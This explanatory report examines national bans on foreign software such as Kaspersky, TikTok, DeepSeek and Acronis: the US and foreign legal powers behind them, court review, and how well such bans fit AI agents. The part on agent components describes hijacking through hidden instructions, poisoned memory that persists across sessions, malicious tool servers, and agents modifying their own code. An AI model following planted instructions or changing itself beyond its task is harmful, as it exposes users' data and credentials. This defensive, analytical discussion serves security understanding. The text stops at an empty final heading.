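# National bans on foreign software as a security tool, and how well they fit AI agents

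## What a software ban is, and what an AI agent is made of

A national ban on foreign software is a rule that keeps a program off government computers, or out of the country altogether, because a rival state might use it to spy or sabotage. The United States has imposed such bans on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, network equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and TikTok, the video app from the Beijing company ByteDance. Several governments have since restricted the chatbot from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In most of these cases, the product had one maker and could be installed and removed.

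An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as reading mail, running code or sending files. Agents are newer than most software, and their parts may come from several companies in several countries. Governments have still started to restrict them with the same measures they use against foreign software. Judging whether those measures suit agents requires knowing what the measures are, what danger they are meant to address, and what an agent is made of.

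### Four kinds of ban

A device ban forbids installing or using a product on government devices or networks. TikTok is the standard example. *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, gave US federal agencies 30 days to find the app on their equipment, delete it and block traffic to it. Agencies could make exceptions for national security, law enforcement and security research, but never for a whole agency. Private citizens could still use TikTok.

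A procurement exclusion stops agencies, and often their contractors, from buying a product or using it in government work. US agencies, for instance, may not buy Huawei's network equipment. A removal order requires agencies to find and remove a product they already have, as the Department of Homeland Security ordered for Kaspersky's software in 2017. One US law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), provides for both, with removal orders applying to existing information systems and exclusion orders to future procurements (Federal Register, 2023). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 201-1—General Regulations* (2021), an exclusion order may cover subcontractors at any tier, and a removal order may cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency.

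The market ban goes furthest, because it prohibits supply to anyone in the country, including private users. From July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* barred Kaspersky from making new agreements to supply its antivirus software to people in the United States. The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, acted under the ICTS rules, which allow the department to prohibit technology transactions involving a "foreign adversary", a government the United States officially lists as hostile.

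In practice, these kinds of ban overlap. Young's memo began as a device ban, but within 90 days agencies also had to keep any requirement to use TikTok out of new contracts, which is a procurement rule. News reports also use "ban" for measures of very different strength, some of which are not bans. In March 2026, Chinese authorities moved against OpenClaw, a popular agent program. According to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company network. Others had to report existing copies for checks and possible removal, and others only needed approval before using it.

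### Threat models, and three things that bans merge

Every ban rests on some account of how the harm would come about. Security specialists write such accounts down as threat models. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. A threat model for a software ban covers who might attack, what they want, what access they have and which route they would use. A route is a path by which a supplier, its government or an outsider could cause harm through the product.

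Suppose a ministry uses a calendar app from a company in a rival state, and that state's intelligence service wants to know whom the minister meets. The service orders the company to help. The company's engineers alter the next update, the minister's phone installs it, and the app copies the appointments to a server abroad. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) calls an ordered chain of events like this a "threat scenario". Writing out the chain shows which weaknesses matter only after an attacker has got past others, and where a defender could break it. Blocking the phone's access to foreign servers would stop the app from sending the appointments abroad, and inspecting updates before installing them might reveal the change.

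Deleting the app also breaks the chain, but the intelligence service still wants the same information. The NIST guide describes "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target or method. The more sophisticated attackers tend to take the path of least resistance. Under the guide, analysts judge the likelihood of a hostile act from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, then combine that likelihood with the size of the harm.

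Public arguments for bans often conflate a supplier's ability to do harm, its government's power to compel it, and evidence that harm has occurred, which a threat model treats separately. The supplier's ability depends on what its product can reach and who can change it, while the government's power depends on law and politics. Either can exist without the other. A domestic company that updates its software automatically has the ability to do harm even if no hostile government can compel it. A foreign company may be subject to a sweeping intelligence law but sell a program that runs on an isolated machine and never updates, so ordering it to cooperate would gain its government little.

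The Kaspersky determination is a useful example because the Bureau of Industry and Security argued the points under separate headings. Russian law compels companies to help the security service, and Kaspersky did not deny that this applied to it. It did dispute the point about ability, maintaining that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated statistics or data that nobody could trace to an individual. The Bureau replied that this protection rested on internal policies, which the company's leaders could change at will. On evidence of harm, the determination describes what Russia "could" do through the software, and its conclusion does not depend on a finding that Kaspersky had already done it.

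The law generally allows bans based on risk, without proof of misuse. Commerce had to find an "undue or unacceptable" risk, and the FASCSA rules likewise define supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or extract data. There is a decent reason for this low standard: successful espionage leaves few traces, and a government that waits for proof may get it only after the files have been taken. But almost any program that updates itself could be turned against its user. If the ability to do harm and a foreign government's jurisdiction were enough, they would justify a ban on nearly all connected software from a listed country. Choosing which cases are worth acting on therefore requires further criteria, such as how deep the product's access goes, what is stored on the machines that run it, or what is known about the foreign government's intent.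 A government's power to compel a company does not by itself show that it intends to use that power against a particular office.

### The parts of an AI agent

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools for taking actions. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.)

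Their worked example is a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The software around the model first gathers the request, the earlier conversation, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools, and sends all this to the model as text. The model returns a structured request to call the weather service. The software makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The model then returns a request to write a file, and so on until the job is finished or the loop reaches its limit. The model only produces text, while other software, possibly on another company's computer, carries out the actions.

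Seven parts matter for what follows.

The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Some companies keep theirs secret, but anyone can download and run the weights of an *open-weight* model. Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto a computer. Whoever runs that computer is the *host* and can see what users send to the model. The host can easily be someone other than the model's developer. DeepSeek receives the text that people type into its own app, but a company can also download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own machines.

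The *agent program* is the software around the model. It passes information to the model, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. One example is OpenClaw, first released in November 2025, which is open source, runs on the user's own computer and can work with a remote or local model.

*Tools* are the programs an agent uses to act, for example to search the web, send an email or run a command. OpenClaw and similar agents also use "skills", which are written instructions for combining tools and may include third-party programs. Pirch and colleagues found marketplaces that offered more than a million skills. Other tools run on outside servers and connect to the agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. These servers describe each tool in ordinary language, and the model uses the descriptions to choose tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points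 out that a malicious server can therefore describe a harmless tool and supply a harmful one.

*Credentials* are the passwords and access keys that let the agent into the user's mail, calendar and other accounts. They determine how much damage a misdirected agent can do. *Memory* is what the agent keeps from one session to the next, often in plain text files. It matters particularly in agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker makes an agent follow hostile instructions hidden in material it reads. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives stealing the user's data and running malicious code as typical aims. The effect of a planted instruction lasts for one session unless the instruction is stored in memory, where it can affect later sessions.

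The last part is the *update channel*, and an agent usually has more than one. The maker issues new versions of the agent program, skill authors revise their skills, and a host can replace the model without changing its name or anything on the user's computer. OpenClaw-style agents can also install skills for themselves or modify their own code. In January 2026, NIST was still asking industry how patching an agent differs from patching ordinary software.

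*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the stronger argument that the openings for attack multiply, rather than just add up, as these parts are combined. The argument is based on how agents are built, not on measurements, but hijacking illustrates it well enough. A poisoned web page is a nuisance to a chatbot but a much more serious threat to an agent with an email password and a memory.

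An agent's parts can come from several companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Companies incorporated in the United States made 21 of them, Chinese companies made five, and companies from Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands made the other four. Only the leading American AI companies and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the rest relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a European agent would usually have run on an American model. Nine of the 30 let the customer choose among model providers, so two customers of the same product could be sending their data to different companies.

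An American agent can also be built on a Chinese model. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its coding agent, without mentioning in the announcement that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts that a developer found out within hours by intercepting the program's traffic and reading the model's name in it. Moonshot then confirmed the connection in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), adding that Cursor had trained the model further and accessed it through a platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI. Dataconomy reported that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger, responding to critics, conceded that leaving out Kimi had been "a miss". The agent thus combined Chinese weights, American retraining and a separate host.

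### Five questions to ask of any ban

The FASCSA rules list factors for officials to weigh before they exclude or remove a product. The questions below overlap with that list but apply equally to a market ban or another country's rules.

1. **Does the danger come from who controls the supplier?** The Code of Federal Regulations includes foreign ownership, ties to a foreign government and the laws of the supplier's home country among the factors, yet it does not authorise an order based solely on foreign ownership. A simple check is to imagine the same product from a domestic company and see how much of the threat model survives.

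2. **Can the banned thing be identified?** A FASCSA recommendation must contain enough information to identify the supplier or product positively. White-labelling, which means selling one company's software inside a product that carries another company's name, makes that harder, and the Bureau of Industry and Security worried about it in the Kaspersky case. Derived models, made by further training, compressing or imitating another model, pose the problem in a new form. Someone would have to decide whether a rule against Kimi covers Composer 2.

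3. **Does removing it close the route?** This depends on whether the attacker needs that product or merely finds it convenient. With an agent it also depends on which part goes and which parts stay behind.

4. **Would a lesser measure close it?** Officials who recommend a FASCSA order must discuss less intrusive measures and explain why these were not reasonably available. For software, such measures include blocking its traffic, running it on an isolated machine, inspecting its updates or giving it fewer permissions.

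5. **Is there a substitute without the same danger?** The work that people did with the banned product still needs doing. They may move to a safer program, to one with the same access and weaker security, or to the banned one on a private phone.

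## How a government bans a product: powers, findings, scope and review

American officials have at least six legal ways to ban a foreign product, and they have used four of them against Kaspersky. The company's case is a useful example because it went through every stage, from the first warnings in Congress to an appeals court.

### The 2017 directive, step by step

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 allows the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to issue "binding operational directives", which are compulsory instructions to federal agencies. The legal threshold is low, because a directive may address a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk.

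The Kaspersky case grew out of warnings in Congress during the spring of 2017, without a formal referral. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, recounts that Senator Marco Rubio asked six intelligence agency heads whether they would install Kaspersky's software on their own computers, and all six said no. On 13 September, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, citing an assessment by several agencies.

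DHS's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) gave agencies 30 days to search their systems and report which Kaspersky products they had found, on how many machines, and how they had searched. By day 60 they had to send the department a removal plan that included the cost, the replacement and any security functions they would lose in the meantime. They had to begin removal at day 90 and report progress every 30 days after that, but the directive set no date for finishing.

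It covered computers that contractors ran for agencies, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, because the 2014 Act puts those outside the department's authority. Duke also left out Kaspersky's training and threat intelligence services, as well as Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. An agency could therefore comply fully and still run Kaspersky code under another brand.

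Kaspersky could reply only after the directive was issued. DHS wrote to the company with its concerns, and the notice in the Federal Register (2017) gave Kaspersky and other affected businesses until 3 November to respond in writing. The Secretary's decision was due 85 days after publication, within a day of the date for starting removal. Kaspersky later argued in court that DHS should have heard from it before issuing the directive, SecurityWeek reported.

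### Six American powers compared

The powers differ mainly in what officials must find and in whom the result binds.

| Power | What officials must find | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| DHS directive | A known or reasonably suspected information security risk | Federal agencies, apart from national security systems and some military and intelligence systems |
| Statute naming a company | No set finding, but Congress may not use the law to punish | Whoever Congress chooses; for Kaspersky, all agencies and their contractors |
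| FASCSA order | A supply chain risk, after considering less intrusive measures | Agencies under the official who signs, and their contractors |
| One agency's exclusion (41 U.S.C. 4713) | That exclusion is necessary for national security and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | Suppliers in one procurement, or one class of procurements, at that agency |
| ICTS rules | A link to a foreign adversary and an undue or unacceptable risk | The supplier, its resellers and others who help it sell in the United States |
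| Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Another body's determination of an unacceptable security risk | Companies that need FCC authorisation for their equipment |

Congress closed most of the gaps in the Kaspersky directive within three months. From October 2018, Section 1634 of the annual defence act barred every part of the federal government from using anything that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". This covers embedded code, and the section makes no exception for national security systems. Contractors may not supply Kaspersky products to agencies or use them to produce work under a contract, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks* (2024). The procurement rule on TikTok also covers contractors' own technology (DHS, *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*).

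FASCSA provides a standing procedure so that Congress does not have to legislate company by company. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several agencies, examines suppliers. The National Law Review explains that it can open a case on its own initiative, at the written request of any government body, or on credible information from an outsider. If the council recommends an order, the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* requires it to notify the supplier, which has 30 days to object. The council may also tell the supplier what changes could lead the council to withdraw the recommendation. All this stays confidential until an official issues an order.

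Under FASCSA, banning a product across the whole government requires orders from three officials: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. They must review their orders at least once a year, and agencies can ask for exceptions, for instance where another safeguard would reduce the risk.

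Almost seven years passed between the Act and the first public order. In September 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it had excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software, from intelligence contracts. The order had been in force since 11 July and has no end date (Morgan Lewis, *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order*, 2025). Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months (*First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*). In July 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security used the same Act to issue an order against DeepSeek, which did not apply to private users (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

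An agency head can act alone under section 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* in the U.S. Code). The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer first make a joint recommendation, and the supplier again has 30 days to respond. The agency head then makes a written determination and informs Congress. If national security is urgently at stake, the agency can exclude the supplier before hearing its response. The agency can also refuse to let a contractor hire a particular company as a subcontractor.

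Neither FASCSA route requires a foreign supplier. The statute's definition of supply chain risk covers acts by "any person", which includes American companies. In March 2026 the Defense Department invoked the Act against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The ICTS rules require a foreign link and also cover the private market. They are based on Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019. They define a transaction very broadly. The law firm Covington lists installation, use, software updates and the hosting of apps for consumers to download. A new version of an AI agent from a listed country could therefore be a transaction, and so could an app store's decision to carry it, if the technology fell into one of the rules' categories.

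Commerce's first prohibition under these rules took nearly three years. The Justice Department asked it to look at Kaspersky in August 2021. According to the law firm Sidley's briefing, *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination*, Commerce then subpoenaed information from the company, consulted other agencies and sent Kaspersky a non-public initial determination. Kaspersky replied in writing and proposed safeguards, which Commerce rejected because they would not have cut the American business off from the Russian operation. In its final determination in June 2024, Commerce prohibited a whole line of business, though many lawyers had expected it to examine particular deals and license some of them.

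Under that ban, new contracts had to stop on 20 July, and updates, resale and Kaspersky's cloud service had to stop on 29 September. Existing customers did not have to delete anything. Covington notes that Commerce did not intend to pursue people who kept using the software, though they would bear the risk of running antivirus software without updates. A market ban can leave more copies in place than a removal order does, at least for a while.

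The FCC must add a product to its Covered List once a national security body has determined that the product poses a danger, a question the FCC does not judge itself. New equipment on the list cannot get the authorisation that most devices with a radio need before sale in the United States. Listing therefore matters more to a maker of routers or drones than to a company that offers downloadable software.

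The list can grow quickly. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) records that the FCC received a determination on foreign drones on 21 December 2025 and acted on it the next day. The entry covers drones and their critical components made in any foreign country, including allies, regardless of who controls the supplier, unless the Department of War or DHS clears a particular type. The determination cites the need for a strong American drone industry as well as the risks of surveillance and sabotage.

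### Why courts defer

Kaspersky filed two lawsuits, one against the directive and one against section 1634. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed both cases in May 2018, stressing that the security of federal networks depends on swift and preventive action. The appeals court upheld the dismissals that November.

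The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the deciding question was whether exclusion was a punishment. Judge Tatel, writing for the court, gave most weight to a "functional test", which compares a law's burden with its stated purpose. A law is punitive under this test only if the burden is so far out of proportion that the stated purpose looks like a cover for something else. A loose fit between the two is not enough.

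Kaspersky suggested milder laws that Congress could have passed, including one that would have expired on a fixed date and one that would have let agencies keep the software if the company left Russia. Congress could also have relied on debarment, the ordinary procedure for disqualifying contractors. The court found that these options would have either protected federal computers less well or barely reduced the burden on Kaspersky. Debarment, for example, stops only future contracts, so agencies could have kept the copies they already had.

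The company made a better argument when it pointed out that many other technology firms do business in Russia. It proposed a general rule for any security company with servers there or dealings with Russian intelligence. The court answered that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first, and that the experts at the hearings had warned about Kaspersky and not about the others. It also found that section 1634 bore little resemblance to historical punishments, such as laws that barred former Confederates and communists from professions. The court reasoned that the government had acted like a customer taking its business elsewhere, and that a company does not suffer disgrace as a person does. Kaspersky's evidence that Congress intended to punish it amounted to a few public remarks by one senator.

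The court accepted that Congress could not know whether the software would ever have done damage, but held that Congress need not "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". A "not insignificant" probability of harm, combined with the size of the possible harm, was enough for a law that the court called "prophylactic, not punitive".

The case ended before trial, so the judges took notice of what witnesses had told Congress about Kaspersky without deciding whether it was true. Nor did any judge decide whether the department's evidence justified the directive, because the court held that the company had no standing to challenge it. Section 1634 already banned everything the directive banned, so striking down the directive would not have helped Kaspersky.

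The court also emphasised that the government had stopped only its own use of the software, and everyone else remained free to buy it. This reasoning does not easily extend to a market ban, where the government is not acting as a customer. In January 2025, the Supreme Court nonetheless upheld a law that could close TikTok to the whole American public.

The U.S. Code limits court review of FASCSA measures. A supplier can petition only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days, and cannot use the normal contract protest process. The judges can overturn a measure that is arbitrary, unconstitutional or beyond the official's authority, but they do not decide for themselves whether the product is dangerous. Anthropic filed such a petition within a week of the Defense Department's notice, and a divided panel ruled against the company in September 2026.

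### How much evidence becomes public

The ICTS route has produced the fullest public reasoning. In the Kaspersky determination, Commerce relied on unclassified material and reported and answered the company's objections, so outsiders could judge the argument. The FCC published the determination on drones in full, although the reasoning in it is based largely on what foreign drones could do.

DHS published the 2017 directive and its timetable but gave the reason in a single sentence about "risks". It put the details in a letter to Kaspersky that other affected businesses could request. Congressional hearings made more information public, some of it unhelpful to the government. In its complaint against the statute, Kaspersky Lab (2018) said DHS officials had testified that there was no conclusive evidence the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

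FASCSA orders can reveal almost nothing. The National Law Review describes the Acronis order as sparse and notes that it gives no reason, so a competitor trying to avoid a similar order can learn nothing from it. Even the supplier receives only as much of the basis for an order as national security and law enforcement interests permit. Orders can also be published late. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek order, dated 24 July 2026, did not appear in the Federal Register until 20 October. Under a parallel power in the U.S. Code, the Defense Department may restrict disclosure if it finds that revealing the information would be riskier than withholding it.

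### How other governments do it

Australia has one of the simplest procedures. The head of the Department of Home Affairs issues a direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's internal security rules. The direction binds government bodies but not businesses or households. The February 2025 direction against Kaspersky gave government bodies until 1 April to remove the software, but they could seek exemptions for national security and regulatory work if they put safeguards in place. The published explanation is a short statement that the products posed an unacceptable risk of foreign interference, espionage and sabotage.

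Britain has a more detailed test for telecom networks. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, a minister can designate a supplier if this is necessary for national security, and can then direct network operators to limit or remove its equipment if that is both necessary and proportionate. The minister must first consult the supplier and the operators, and must lay the designation and direction before Parliament, but can skip either step if it would harm national security. The government designated Huawei in October 2022 and published the notice with its reasons.

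India bans apps through a law on blocking online content. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order internet providers, app stores and other intermediaries to block public access on grounds that include sovereignty, defence and public order. In practice, such an order works as a market ban. Officials must record their reasons in writing, but the 2009 rules keep requests and actions confidential. In an emergency, officials can block first and put the order to a review committee within 48 hours. When India blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, the government issued a press release that listed the apps and described the threat in general terms.

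The European Union is still writing its rules. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act that would build on an approach *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) traces to the 5G Security Toolbox of 2020, a set of recommended measures for mobile networks. Under the original draft, the Commission or at least three member states could request a joint risk assessment of a supply chain. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), mobile operators would have up to 36 months after the publication of a list of high-risk suppliers to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. That is much longer than the 90 days in the Kaspersky directive, but replacing network equipment also takes longer than uninstalling software.

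The draft would also have let the Commission designate countries as sources of cyber risk, so that a supplier's ties to one of them could lead to its exclusion from essential infrastructure. By early December 2026, EU governments had reportedly dropped that part for fear of Chinese economic retaliation. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, writes that regulators would now assess individual companies while keeping the power to ban or remove their equipment. Each case would take longer to build, but could also be better, because officials could no longer rely mainly on a company's nationality. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that declining to name adversaries might weaken Europe's geopolitical influence.

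China has a public procedure but does not always use it. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It mentioned "relatively serious" problems without describing any. China never officially publishes some other restrictions, and outsiders learn of them from employees and journalists, as they did with the OpenClaw instructions of March 2026. The supplier then has no text to respond to and no clear way to find out whom the ban covers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 on a directive known as Document 79, which required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Officials showed it to executives but did not let them make copies.

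## Antivirus software: deep access and remote updates

An antivirus program must be able to read every file on a computer, because any file might carry malware. It needs enough control to remove malware and to keep malware from switching it off. It also needs updates from its maker, often several times a day. These features would be just as useful to a spy. When the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software in June 2024, it based its threat model on them and did not have to allege that the company had added anything malicious.

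### The chain of claims

The Commerce Department first considered Russian law. The company that owns the rights to the software is Russian, and its founder, chief executive and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, lives in Russia. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security relied on a 2017 report for DHS, in which the legal scholar Peter Maggs explained that the duty to help the FSB, Russia's security service, may include installing FSB-supplied equipment for obtaining information stored on computers.

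The Bureau's evidence of Russia's intentions included cases such as the 2020 American charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over destructive malware. Such cases are good evidence that Russia attacks foreign computers, but weaker evidence that it would risk one of its most successful technology companies to do so.

If the FSB could use Kaspersky's software, it would gain access to everything on a machine, because the software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Bureau wrote that antivirus software "necessarily" works there, which is a little too strong. Apple has been moving security programs out of the kernel on Macs since about 2020. But these programs still need permission to read nearly every file, so the move does little to prevent spying.

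Kaspersky's cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network, could be used to extract information from customers' computers. Participating computers send the company data about suspicious files, which the program identifies using proprietary "threat indicators" that the company can change daily. An indicator normally describes some feature of malware. If an engineer wrote one that matched the name of a weapons programme, computers that held documents with that name would report them, and to their users this would look like ordinary virus scanning. The service can also collect a computer's location, its running programs, some of the websites its user visits and the names of user accounts. Kaspersky kept data from North American users on Swiss servers, but the Bureau was more worried about who could log in to the company's systems, including staff in Russia.

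Updates could carry malware to a customer's machine. Kaspersky could also withhold from selected customers the update that recognises a particular virus, and Russian hackers could then use that virus against them. Anyone who inspected the updates those customers did receive would find nothing wrong.

Kaspersky could help Russian hackers even without modifying its antivirus software. By scanning computers worldwide, the company learns which machines run which software, and it often finds new vulnerabilities before they become public. A hacker with both pieces of information would know which machines to attack and how.

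These risks are harder to avoid because other companies built Kaspersky's technology into their own products, a practice known as white-labelling. Check Point's ZoneAlarm, for example, long used Kaspersky's detection engine. The Bureau feared that such code could reach computers with highly sensitive data without anyone there knowing where it came from. Its ban therefore covers other companies' products that contain Kaspersky software as well as Kaspersky's own.

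The whole argument depends on Russian jurisdiction, because the other claims would describe almost any antivirus company. The cloud service, malicious updates and withheld updates are separate risks, so a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

### Why good virus detection did not count

Commerce did not dispute that Kaspersky was good at catching viruses. It argued that better security for individual customers does not necessarily improve national security, and that the issue was whether Russia could use the products "strategically to cause harm". This is reasonable, since a program could stop every criminal attack for ten years and still let an intelligence service into one ministry. Good detection may even increase the danger slightly, because more people install a program that works well.

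The quality of the software does affect how much harm a ban does, however. In its reply to the determination, Kaspersky (2024) predicted that the ban would mainly benefit cybercrime, because it would restrict cooperation between security experts in different countries. The company also complained that customers would have to hurry to replace software they preferred. The published determination has no estimate of what customers would lose. The loss was probably small for most Americans, who could choose among several good competitors, but a country with fewer suppliers might lose more.

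### The safeguards Commerce rejected

Kaspersky proposed several ways to reduce the risk without a ban. The determination describes them only in general terms, but the company described them itself a month later in *A shield of trust*. Commerce had a different objection to each type of proposal.

| What Kaspersky offered | Why Commerce found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| Changes to the staff and operations of its American business | The business would still depend on the Russian operation, whose staff would keep their access and remain subject to Russian law |
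| Local processing of customers' data, with outsiders checking what the company received | Engineers abroad could still build vulnerabilities into the source code |
| Outside review of program code and updates | Kaspersky could still withhold updates or misuse its access to customers' machines |

Kaspersky's offer to let outsiders review its updates went further than most software companies would go. In the strictest version, an independent reviewer reporting to a local regulator could stop any code before it reached customers. The reviewer would sign each approved update so that nobody could alter it afterwards. The reviewer would also get a copy of Kaspersky's build system, and could use it to compile the program independently and compare the result with what the company had shipped.

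Such a reviewer would have a good chance of catching crude malware, and might notice if an update went to only some customers. A vulnerability disguised as a programmer's mistake would be much harder to spot, especially with new updates arriving all day. Code review also could not stop an engineer in Moscow from passing information about customers' computers to the FSB.

Commerce weakened its case by objecting that none of the proposed data safeguards would be "completely effective". Hardly any security measure is, so this standard would rule out almost every alternative to a ban. Commerce's more specific objections are stronger, particularly the one about staffing.

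Kaspersky complained that Commerce had "simply ignored" the proposal, which seems inconsistent with the department's account. Commerce says officials met the company in December 2023, received its written proposals on 3 January 2024 and asked for more information six days later. But the department put its detailed answers in a confidential appendix to protect business information, so outsiders cannot tell how seriously officials considered the strictest form of review.

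### What is known about actual misuse

The main public allegation of misuse dates from October 2017, a few weeks after DHS ordered federal agencies to remove the software. The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen secret files from the home computer of a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, and had apparently found them through the Kaspersky program installed there. Days later, The New York Times reported that American officials had learned of the operation from Israeli intelligence officers. The Israelis had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources.

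Kaspersky published a different account that autumn. It said its software had detected the NSA's hacking tools on an American computer in 2014, as it would any other malware, and uploaded a suspicious archive for analysis. An analyst found source code and documents with classification markings in the archive and told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the files deleted. The company said it had shared them with nobody. It also said the computer's owner had switched off the antivirus to run a tool for pirating Microsoft Office, and that this tool had installed other malware, through which somebody else could have taken the files.

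The accounts agree that Kaspersky's software copied secret American files to the company's servers. This confirms one part of the threat model, that a routine scan can collect an intelligence agency's documents from a private home. But the accounts differ on whether the files then reached Russian intelligence, and if so, how. The company could have handed them over willingly or under a legal order, or an employee could have passed them on secretly. Russian hackers could also have broken into Kaspersky's network, as the Israelis reportedly did, in which case Russia's power to compel the company would have played no part.

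No public evidence settles the matter. In December 2017 an NSA employee pleaded guilty to keeping secret material at home. News reports identified this as the same case, but the published court papers did not mention Kaspersky. Commerce's published determination does not mention the episode.

Commentators have nevertheless treated the question as settled. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Kaspersky Ban Shows What Can Happen When Antivirus Goes Bad*, calls the program "back doored" without giving evidence. Kaspersky dismisses the accusations against it as "zero-evidence claims", which is hard to reconcile with its admission that it received the files. Classified evidence may exist, but the public case for the ban is still about what Russia could do.

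### What the bans did

Kaspersky software was less common in the US government than the alarm of 2017 might suggest. That November, DHS official Jeanette Manfra told a congressional committee that 96 of 102 agencies had reported their findings, and that about 15 percent of them had found some trace of it. For most agencies, then, complying meant little more than conducting a search. The percentage does not show how sensitive the affected machines were.

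The 2024 ban affected many more people. Commerce announced it on 20 June but allowed updates until 29 September, so for just over three months Americans could keep receiving updates from a company that their government believed Russia could use for sabotage. Stopping the updates at once would have exposed users to ordinary criminals before they had found a replacement.

Commerce exempted Kaspersky's training, consulting and reports on hackers' activities from the ban if they were purely informational or educational, since none of these gives the company a way into a customer's computer. Commerce also put three Kaspersky entities on a list that cuts them off from American goods and technology, and the Treasury sanctioned twelve board members and senior executives, according to *BIS issues first ICTS ban prohibiting sales and updates to Kaspersky products*. Kaspersky began closing its American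 business in July.

In September 2024, many American customers discovered that an unfamiliar program called UltraAV had replaced Kaspersky on their Windows computers. Kaspersky had arranged to transfer about a million customers to UltraAV's American owner, Pango. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but many did not realise that it would install the new program without asking. It said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection.

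Kaspersky probably meant well, and the switch kept people protected, but it also demonstrated the access that worried the Commerce Department. Kaspersky had removed its own security program from a very large number of computers and installed another company's without the owners doing anything, and it could have installed something else just as easily. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, remarked that the company had total control of its customers' machines.

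DHS has since made a similar argument about backup software, which also has to read everything on a computer. Its order, published in October 2026, requires civilian agencies to remove products made by the Swiss company Acronis by late January 2027. The law firm Wiley's briefing, *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), notes that the department cited the tools' "privileged or root access." The order also encourages agencies to watch for unusual data transfers in the meantime.

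Acronis's connection with Russia is looser than Kaspersky's. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny*, reports that officials examined the company's Russian ties under several administrations. But the Russian trade site CNews reports in *Бегство из России не помогло. Власти США запретили софт Acronis* [Fleeing Russia did not help. US authorities banned Acronis software] (2026) that Acronis left Russia in early 2022 and that the Swedish investment fund EQT later bought it. Officials may know of remaining ties that they have not made public. If not, the order gives other companies less reason to leave a hostile country, since leaving may not save them from a ban.

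### The same reasoning in Beijing

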